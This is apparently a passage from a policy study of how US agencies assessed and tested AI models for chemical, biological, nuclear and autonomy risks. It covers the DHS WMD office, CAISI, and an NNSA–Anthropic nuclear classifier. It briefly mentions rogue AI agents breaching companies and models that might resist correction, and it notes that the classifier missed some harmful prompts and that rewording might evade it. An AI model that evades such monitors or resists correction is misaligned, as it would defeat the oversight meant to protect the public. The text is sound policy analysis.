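The job of writing the CBRN assessment went to Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Callahan (2024) described the office's task as protecting the country from CBRN threats in *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, her March testimony to a House subcommittee. The work suited that mission, but the office's own future was uncertain. According to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023), its legal authorisation would expire on 21 December 2023, 52 days after Biden signed the order, unless Congress acted. Hundreds of employees stood to lose their jobs, and Callahan told lawmakers that she had just led an "emotionally fraught" staff meeting.

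The programs that governments inherited from earlier decades had sometimes been weakened. Homeland Security's work on these weapons had also shrunk earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) reported that the department had cancelled dozens of training exercises and that scores of scientists and policy experts had left.

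The office still met its deadline. The 180 days ran out on Saturday 27 April 2024, and DHS (2024) announced the CBRN report the following Monday, together with the infrastructure guidelines due under section 4.3. At first the public could see only a fact sheet. The 24-page report came out on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

The office's main warning, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), was that wide access to AI could make hostile people better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks. Axios noted that the office found some chemical and biological models failed often or made things up, but expected further development to make them more accurate. The office also saw uses for AI in tracing an attack to its source and checking whether states were complying with weapons agreements.

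In an interview with FedScoop, *DHS official*, Callahan said people had told her that ChatGPT was like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be like a graduate student. The work still mostly stayed on a screen. She thought the danger of it moving into the physical world was perhaps three to five years away, and that even then this would be hard to do.

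The office's recommendations appear in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Many of them are established security practices with AI added:

- Sellers of high-risk tools and services would check who their customers were.
- Biological laboratories would consider making one official responsible for guarding the point at which a digital design becomes a physical substance.
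- Custodians of sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, would keep it out of public databases from which AI could learn.
- People who test AI models would receive training on CBRN threats, once they had passed a background check or obtained a security clearance.
- Officials would write AI risks into the existing national biodefence plan and into three existing presidential memoranda.

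The office also wanted a "safe harbor" for people who report a problem. Callahan explained part of this to Nover with "if you see something, say something", Homeland Security's existing slogan asking the public to report signs of terrorism. A laboratory worker or supplier who noticed something odd would tell the government and might avoid prosecution for an accidental part in it.

This is good evidence that officials could treat AI as another case of a familiar threat. Callahan's team had six months and an uncertain future, but it could apply "pathway defeat" to AI without a theory of machine behaviour.

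One recommendation came close to a weapons trigger. The government would write sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", though FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. The recommendation fell short of a trigger because it attached no duty to crossing a threshold beyond the general aim of improving the models. The office also wanted a standard framework under which outsiders would test models before release and companies would report hazards afterwards.

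Biden had asked for recommendations on regulation, but the office was reluctant to offer any. "We're not leading with regulations," Callahan told FedScoop, because both the president and her department's secretary thought that AI rules might come too late to address current problems. She put more weight on the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. She thought the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". An office with CBRN expertise could help them. The office's CBRN background made it easy to produce an assessment and advice, but on this occasion it did little to produce binding rules.

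Callahan also differed slightly from her own report on the interagency process. The report lists the scattering of AI work across agencies as one of the country's difficulties, because it can hinder information sharing and regulation. Callahan thought the scattering might be a strength, since departments with different legal powers can attack a problem from several sides. Both views are plausible, though scattered work helps most when someone keeps track of all the departments.

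Although Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, the office wrote mainly about chemical and biological ones. Callahan gave FedScoop two reasons. Chemical formulas and biological "recipes" are widely available on the open internet, where AI models can learn from them, while research on nuclear and radiological weapons often sits on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was also preparing a classified report on nuclear threats, and her office had "ceded" the nuclear and radiological questions to it. Energy's spokesperson told FedScoop that this work was still going on. Two departments therefore divided the work in the single category's first real use for AI.

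### Who would test for what

The memorandum that section 4.8 called for came on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) covered the government's own use of AI, as planned, and also specified which agency would test companies' models for each danger.

Most of the unclassified work went to the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST. Biden made it the companies' main point of contact with the government and told Commerce to build a lasting capability for voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Agencies with classified knowledge would run classified tests in their areas of expertise.

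| Risk | Lead agency | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | AI Safety Institute; National Security Agency for classified tests | Yes | Yes, with the capability due in 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Yes | Yes, with the capability due in 120 days and first evaluations in 180 |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified tests | Yes | Only a roadmap, due in 210 days, and an Energy pilot project, due in 270 |
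| System autonomy | AI Safety Institute | Yes | None assigned |

System autonomy is the risk in the table closest to loss of control. Within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, the institute was to test whether at least two frontier models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. In 2023 the subject had been an item in companies' reports. Now the American government had an office assigned to test for it, at least for a while.

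The institute also had to issue guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities. For this guidance, the memorandum specifies biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not autonomy. Eight agencies were to prioritize AI safety research, including research on how models work internally, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

Autonomy may have lacked a classified evaluator because unclassified tests were enough, not because of neglect. A department needs classified tests when a question to the model, or a correct answer, would reveal a secret. The Department of Energy has many such secrets about warheads, but nobody in government had a comparable number about AI systems escaping control.

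Classified work brought benefits besides secrecy. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, was to build facilities for running the tests, develop automated evaluations and keep them up to date. The department then had to send the president an assessment at least once a year and advise whether any problem needed correcting. A finding on autonomy, by contrast, would reach the president in the institute's annual report, alongside findings on everything else the institute tested.

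The 2023 order had asked for "a particular focus on biological weapons", but a year later classified testing for biological and chemical threats was the least developed part of the CBRN work. Energy could begin on nuclear threats almost at once because that one department held all the staff, facilities and secrets it needed. But three agencies first had to agree on a roadmap for biological and chemical threats, in consultation with the Pentagon. They had to consider, among other things, how to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for an offensive weapons programme. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help to interpret the results, and Energy would provide the pilot facilities.

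Existing offices therefore covered some parts of the category better than others. If having an existing office speeds up the work, one office with strong responsibility should help more than three with partial responsibility. The deadlines roughly follow that pattern, though not exactly, because biology also raises treaty-law problems that nuclear testing on a computer does not.

The earliest of these testing deadlines was 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump succeeded Biden, and the last was in July, so the winner of the November 2024 election would decide what became of the plan. A classified annex covers further matters, including adversaries' use of AI, so the public text may understate what some agencies had to do.

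### What survived the change of administration

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. That removed the instruction to collect developers' test results, including any on self-replication.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, the department asked the center to focus on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These were the first three items on the list that Biden had given the institute. The announcement omitted the fourth, system autonomy.

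The three are only examples, so CAISI can still test for other things. But the change fits the argument about institutional homes rather well. Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons had sponsors elsewhere in the government, such as the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. Only the institute sponsored work on autonomy, so a new secretary could drop it from the list without taking work away from any other department. The word "demonstrable" may be enough to explain the omission, since it is easier to show an official a model that finds a software flaw than one that might someday resist correction.

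It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum still applies. If it does, Commerce still has to assess system autonomy. The memorandum was a separate directive, so the end of the executive order did not automatically cancel it, but its first sentence describes it as fulfilling section 4.8 of that order. In practice, parts of the memorandum's design have outlasted the order. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, describes CAISI as companies' primary contact in government, the same role Biden gave the institute, but now on Lutnick's authority.

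The May announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before release, continue testing them afterwards and carry out other research. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The memorandum had set a target of two evaluations in the first 180 days. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40, some of them on advanced models that companies had not released.

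Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. This lets evaluators see capabilities that refusals would hide. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen might be able to explain it, and someone who stole its weights could train the refusal away.

Other departments take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 and CAISI now convenes. Experts on AI and national security from across the government may join evaluations and regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The taskforce is an ordinary interagency process. It has continued under a president who rescinded the order behind much of the early work, and agencies concerned with weapons and hacking had their own reasons to keep attending.

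The count of 40 doesn't show how much CAISI tests for each risk. NIST's announcement refers to national security throughout but doesn't mention CBRN weapons or loss of control. Another stated aim is to understand "the state of international AI competition", and some evaluations may have more to do with China's progress than with safety.

In June 2026 the White House added a second arrangement, this one for cyberattacks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order covered the models most capable at cyber operations and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. *Trump order sets AI security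 benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reported that the order also provided for classified benchmarks.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). An agent that breaks into a company against its operators' wishes seems to be a case of lost control as well as a cyberattack. The framework, however, measured hacking ability. Such a test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether it would do so without instructions. The framework may also cover whether a model would act without instructions, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it.

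The newest federal tests addressed cyberattacks, which section 4.3 of the old order had covered. CBRN weapons remained part of CAISI's work but gained no comparable new programme. Familiarity may explain why both have fared better than loss of control, but it does not explain why cyberattacks moved ahead of CBRN weapons. The most obvious explanation for that is the alarm over Mythos that spring.

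### The WMD office closes

While CAISI was signing agreements, the office that had written the 2024 report was ceasing to exist. Formed in 2018 from two older offices, it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Congress needed to renew its authorisation in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul used procedural manoeuvres to hold up the renewal. The office carried on without it, which made it an easy target for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

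The Office of Management and Budget moved the office's money to other Homeland Security accounts in the administration's 2026 budget. In *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, the official who led the office from 2023 to 2025 argued against closing it. The article opens with a swarm of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium, evidently a more vivid argument for keeping the office than its help to AI developers, which was a small part of its work.

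Congress sided with the administration. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the spending bill, *Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, describes the change as having "dissolved an agency whose authorization terminated". Legis1, summarising a Congressional Research Service report from August 2026, counted the change as the administration's one major win in a bill that blocked nine of its other significant proposals for the department.

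The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, details the transfers. The bill itself, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 7147* (2026), gives that statement formal effect for most of the department, including these transfers. In all, about $375 million a year moved to different offices within Homeland Security.

| New owner | Main functions transferred | Funding, $ million |
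|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Training and exercises, biological support, grants to cities | 217 |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, biosurveillance centre | 57 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics, development of detectors | 54 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors at ports and borders | 42 |
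| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | 5 |

The part of the statement that divides up the office does not mention AI. The most likely recipient of the AI work is the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, which received the CBRN risk assessments. Congress also told the secretary to appoint one coordinator for CBRN and explosive threats across the department, and to explain within 90 days how the department would keep the office's former work from declining.

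Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a specialist blog post of 19 May, confirmed that the office no longer existed. Coyle thought some of the transfers sensible, because customs officers already work where the radiation monitors stand and the emergency management agency already runs much of the department's training. But the subject lost rank. An assistant secretary had led the office, and a career civil servant would now coordinate the work without commanding most of the people who do it. Coyle therefore expected the subject to carry much less influence in the department.

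For AI, the closure of the WMD office matters most where the 2024 memorandum relied on Homeland Security. The department was to supply threat information and expertise for classified biological and chemical tests, the least ready part of the CBRN plan. Its specialists remain, but they now report to several managers, and an AI company that wants advice on a chemical threat has no obvious single office to call. Nuclear testing at the Energy Department and unclassified testing at CAISI never depended on the WMD office in the same way.

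The closure also limits how much can be credited to this office. It helped at the beginning, when Biden wanted an assessment in six months and Callahan's staff could write one. By the time Congress dissolved the office, CAISI had run dozens of evaluations with help from experts at other agencies, and that testing continued afterward. The shared category may have mattered more than any one office, since several departments kept working under it after one lost its specialist office.

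Coyle also pointed out that Congress had not rewritten the statute that created the office, so federal law still provided for an assistant secretary to lead it. In September 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026) reported that emerging technologies were forcing Homeland Security to rethink how it detects biological agents. The officials who spoke for the department in that article came from its Science and Technology Directorate.

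## Classified knowledge and secret testing

The end of the WMD office did not interrupt nuclear tests of AI models, because those tests depend on secrets that the Energy Department holds. An AI company can hire virologists and chemists to judge its model's answers, but a former warhead designer who did the same in an ordinary office would be breaking the law. Developers who wanted to know whether their models posed nuclear weapons risks therefore had to ask the government.

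### Why a company cannot mark its own nuclear test

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them.

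Anyone who wants to see Restricted Data needs a security clearance, which the government grants if it decides, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with secrets up to a certain level. The person must also need the information for their work and keep it on approved computers in approved buildings. Private firms can meet these conditions, and contractors run the national weapons laboratories, but an AI developer's ordinary staff and servers do not meet them.

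If a developer without security-cleared staff tests a model alone, its staff cannot tell whether a confident answer about weapon design is dangerous or a plausible mistake. If one of them did know, marking the answer "correct" could itself disclose a secret, because it would confirm which of many published guesses is true.

If a model works out a correct design detail from public sources, the company may be storing Restricted Data on its server. Courts have barely tested whether information derived this way can be restricted. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it.

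Biden's 2024 memorandum put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risks and required its yearly assessment to recommend any action necessary to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. Biden also told defence, energy and intelligence officials to consider how AI might affect decisions about declassifying documents, since AI had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. A document that was safe to release ten years ago may no longer be safe if a model can infer what it leaves out.

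### From red-teaming to a classifier

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* described the work that November. NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by trying to make the models give out information useful for a weapon. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

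This arrangement gave cleared specialists access to the model, so the company never had to receive the secrets. The specialists could ask realistic questions and compare the answers with what they knew. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counter-proliferation, told Axios that the agency was "uniquely situated" for such work, a claim that the law makes close to literally true.

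After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began building a tool to catch dangerous conversations. Anthropic described the process in these steps:

1. NNSA staff wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development and not energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
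3. Using examples from NNSA, they generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Artificial prompts let Anthropic keep its users' conversations private and let NNSA keep its secrets.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.
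5. Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, announced it in August 2025, and offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The list of indicators matters most because it let NNSA share a useful conclusion without revealing the secret information behind it. Similarly, a customs officer can learn which parts to look for without learning how a warhead works.

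None of this amounts to a weapons trigger, because the classifier monitors what users ask and imposes no duty when a model becomes more capable. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and other companies may ignore the offer. Government adoption went as far as testing by NNSA, and a company then added a safeguard that no law required.

### What 96 per cent accuracy means

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a test of 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign.

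Harmful conversations are far rarer among real users. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The usefulness of its alarms would then depend on the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
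| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The test cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because finding no false alarms among 80 benign prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because in the example a classifier that called every conversation harmless would be right 99.99 per cent of the time while missing every harmful one.

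The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic then ran the flagged conversations through a second system that reviews several together, and it correctly classified them as harmless. A second check makes a fairly high rate of false alarms tolerable. If it cleared 99 in every 100, the 10,000 false alarms in the top row would fall to about 100.

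Anthropic's best evidence from real use came when the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know about the classifier. This shows that the classifier can work on prompts from outside the original test, though an employee on a routine exercise may be easier to catch than a weapons engineer hiding their purpose.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2 per cent of the harmful conversations as benign. Someone who tried many wordings might evade it more often.

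These figures all describe the filter, not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons or how much it could help someone build one. NNSA's specialists had spent a year on that question, but Anthropic did not disclose their findings.

### The government falls out with its partner

In February 2026 the partnership ran into a dispute over military use of Claude, unrelated to nuclear secrets. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the administration had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions because it wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement.

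*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of it. Anthropic could presumably keep running a classifier it had already built, but without NNSA it would have nobody to update the indicators or check a new version against classified knowledge. A company that depends on the government for this work therefore needs to stay on good terms with it.

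The rupture was only partial. In June, an American official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret-level Restricted Data, which it had set up with Amazon Web Services. Such a cloud could host AI models alongside nuclear secrets, although NNSA described it as a milestone in its digital modernisation.

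President Trump ordered the newest programme of secret testing, which covers hacking ability, on 2 June. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which the government asks to see before release.

### Four weapons, unequal secrets

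Within CBRN, the state's advantage is greatest for nuclear weapons. Governments paid for nearly all the research and kept the results, so most of the important knowledge has stayed with them.

Radiological weapons do not depend on comparable design secrets. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day, and a weapon can scatter this material without a nuclear explosion. Officials do have sensitive information about how well these sources are guarded and who has tried to steal them. The Energy Department received the radiological work along with the nuclear work, and its laboratories have relevant expertise, but classified knowledge gives it less of an advantage than it does with nuclear weapons.

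Much of the chemistry of older warfare agents has been in the open literature for decades, so a private company can write a serious test. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a benchmark from the AI company Scale that is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Nobody could lawfully publish a nuclear equivalent whose answers were real design secrets.

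Biology is more open still, because scientists routinely publish the genomes of pathogens and the methods for working with them. Biden's memorandum reflected this openness by asking the National Science Foundation to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data. Voluntary standards are unnecessary for nuclear warhead designs, because publishing them is already illegal.

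The government has some biological secrets, such as intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, so it wanted classified biological tests. But a developer can learn a good deal without classified material, as Anthropic did with its virology tasks. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) likewise distinguished nuclear from biological work, with NNSA leading on nuclear and radiological risk but only helping to coordinate work on chemical and biological threats.

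The order of classified testing complicates the claim that the shared CBRN category eased adoption. Under the memorandum, classified testing for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks came before classified testing for biological and chemical weapons, even though cyberattacks are outside CBRN. Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks each have an agency with a large store of secret expertise, the NNSA for nuclear weapons and the NSA for cyberattacks. Secret expertise therefore predicts which threats got classified tests first better than membership in CBRN does.

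### Whether chatbots matter to a bomb programme

Many weapons experts doubt that a chatbot would much help someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked specialists how AI might affect each stage of making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Their study, funded by the Pentagon agency that works against such weapons, used a survey, interviews and a workshop over a year. They concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized any of the three, and summed up its effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility".

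Bajema and Zarka argue that an AI model needs large amounts of relevant data, and that general-purpose models learn mainly from the internet. If the important details of a weapon are secret, a model has had little chance to learn them. Bajema and Zarka also think analysts seldom ask why a state or a terrorist group would choose AI for this purpose. Greater ability does not create the intention to use it, and someone with a design still has to obtain the material, build the weapon and deliver it.

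The best argument for secret testing is that only someone who knows the secrets can confirm that a model does not contain them. A model might combine scattered public facts that officials had kept apart, the danger Biden raised about redacted documents. The study also relies on expert opinion because there are few historical cases. Since a nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people, a year of red-teaming seems reasonable.

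Secrecy gives the government its greatest advantage in testing models, but it also keeps the most dangerous material out of their training data. If the sceptics are right, the government may be best equipped to test for the weapon that a chatbot is least likely to help with. Officials who chose their tests only by the likelihood of AI assistance would probably have started with biology. They could start with nuclear weapons in large part because of what the Energy Department already had.

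### Results that nobody outside can check

When a test is secret, the public has to trust both the examiner and the company. The accounts of the Mythos test show how little information outsiders may have. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this claim to the head of the NSA. The anonymous official who spoke to Finley said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Breaking into a system is much more serious than finding a weakness in it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so readers could not tell which account was right.

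In the cyber programme, even the rules are secret. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but withheld the text, the metrics and the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By early September, federal agencies had been sued. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, described fears that officials could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. These are allegations, but they are hard to disprove while the framework is secret.

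The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

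This is a sensible way to address technical errors, but it does less to address distrust, because these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and an assessor may hesitate to embarrass a sponsor. Agencies could help by also publishing what they safely can, such as the number of models tested, the size of each test and whether any model led to a change in safeguards. NNSA and Anthropic showed that some disclosure is possible when they released accuracy figures for a classifier built on classified work.

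### When a test looks like a weapons programme

A classified test can also alarm other governments. To find out whether a model could help design a dangerous pathogen, officials have to give it tasks that resemble designing one. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on biological agents for protective purposes but not hostile ones, so whether the work is allowed depends largely on a government's intentions, which are hard to demonstrate when the testing is secret.

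In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but some arms-control experts thought such secret projects strained the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI test that measures how far a novice could get has a similar purpose, and foreign officials could view it with the same suspicion.

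Biden's memorandum anticipated this suspicion. Testers can reduce the risk by using harmless stand-ins, keeping the work on computers and explaining their methods to allies. Each measure has a drawback. A stand-in may be a poor guide to the real task, and a detailed explanation may reveal what the test was supposed to protect.

Testing chatbots on nuclear weapons causes less difficulty, since the United States openly has nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. NNSA staff questioning a chatbot would hardly change what other governments believe about American warheads.

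### Expertise that companies hold

For loss of control, the positions of government and industry are roughly reversed. To judge whether a model might resist correction, an examiner wants to know how its developer trained it, how the model behaved during development and what researchers have learned about its internal workings. Companies have most of this information and treat much of it as a trade secret, and no government archive contains the right answers.

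Biden's memorandum acknowledged that deep expertise in AI was largely "concentrated in the private sector". To make up for a shortage of talent, it told security agencies to change their hiring practices, including by speeding up clearances. A government clearance would not give new recruits access to a company's secrets.

NNSA could give Anthropic a judgment that the company could not lawfully make for itself, so Anthropic had good reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. An official who wants to test for loss of control, by contrast, has to ask the company for the model and often for much of the knowledge needed to interpret the results. In return, the official can offer an independent opinion, which the company may value less.

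Because studying whether a model evades instructions involves no state secrets, researchers at universities and non-profit organisations need no security clearance to do it, publish their methods or let others repeat the experiment. They still need enough access to the model, and for unreleased systems the developer decides who gets it.

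## Control lists and thresholds

Much of the equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons is ordinary, and vaccine makers, breweries and pesticide plants buy it every year. Governments can't keep such widely used equipment secret, so they publish lists of it and require sellers to get permission before exporting it.

### How a control list works

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms. A drug company needs one to make vaccines, and a weapons programme could use the same tank. The Australia Group, made up of 42 countries and the European Union, agrees common export controls on chemical and biological items. Its control list includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more and can grow microorganisms without releasing aerosols. The group formed in 1985, after Iraq had used ordinary trade to supply its chemical weapons programme. It has no treaty and cannot punish anyone,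 so each member writes the controls into its own law.

In the United States, that law is the Commerce Control List. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's watchdog, describes how Commerce keeps the list, requires licences for the items on it and investigates violations. The list's entry for the fermenter has four parts: a named item, a technical parameter (20 litres), a licence requirement for shipment to countries outside the Australia Group, and a penalty. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

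The exporter can read the tank's volume from a data sheet, and a customs officer can check it. Officials consider the buyer's intentions when deciding whether to grant a licence, but nobody has to know those intentions to tell that the tank needs one.

The US select agent rules apply the same method inside the country. They list several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a laboratory must register with the government before possessing, using or transferring them. The FBI checks the people who will have access. The rules also set quantity thresholds for toxins, so a laboratory may keep very small amounts without registering. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration can bring five years in prison.

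Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have controls of this kind. States must not support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw those groups' efforts and any help or finance for them. They must also account for and guard the materials involved, police their borders, and enforce export controls with penalties. The resolution encourages states to draw up control lists but does not supply one. It defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by treaties and international arrangements or included on national lists. An AI model would therefore fall under that part of the resolution only if one of these covered it.

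### The two numbers in the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 brought this method into AI policy. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which a company may not know until it has trained and tested the model. The Biden administration therefore decided who had to report to the government by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company could calculate in advance.

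Commerce was to define and update the technical conditions. In the meantime, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data (the strings of letters that record DNA, RNA and proteins).

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would pass the general threshold in about 11 and a half days and the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes.

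The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, not because officials thought they were a thousand times more dangerous. A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all of them. When the company EvolutionaryScale released its protein model ESM3 in 2024, it reported about 10^24 training operations, which was ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one.

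The lower threshold for biology shows that officials worried enough about that danger to give it its own rule, but it is weaker evidence of concern about CBRN weapons as a group. Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons had no threshold of their own, and neither did the evasion of human control. For a separate rule about foreigners who train models on American cloud services, the order asked Commerce to decide which models might help with malicious hacking, and the interim threshold was again 10^26.

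The threshold of 10^23 operations also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A university's protein model could pass the threshold and still be too small and too specialised to meet the definition. Lawyers might have argued for years about whether such a model counted, but President Trump rescinded the order before Commerce had set permanent conditions.

Export controls had used operation counts for decades. American companies needed licences to sell computers to many countries if the machines exceeded a set number of operations per second, partly because nuclear weapon designers use fast computers. These limits kept going out of date. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the government had classified it as a weapon, and officials soon raised the limit. The compute threshold therefore has partly nuclear origins, but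 the old computer controls also served conventional military purposes. Officials could probably have borrowed the idea even if nobody had grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one name.

### Screening orders for DNA

The order applies the old lists most clearly to synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send as text, then mail them the molecule. Someone who could not get a listed pathogen from a laboratory might try to buy its genetic material instead.

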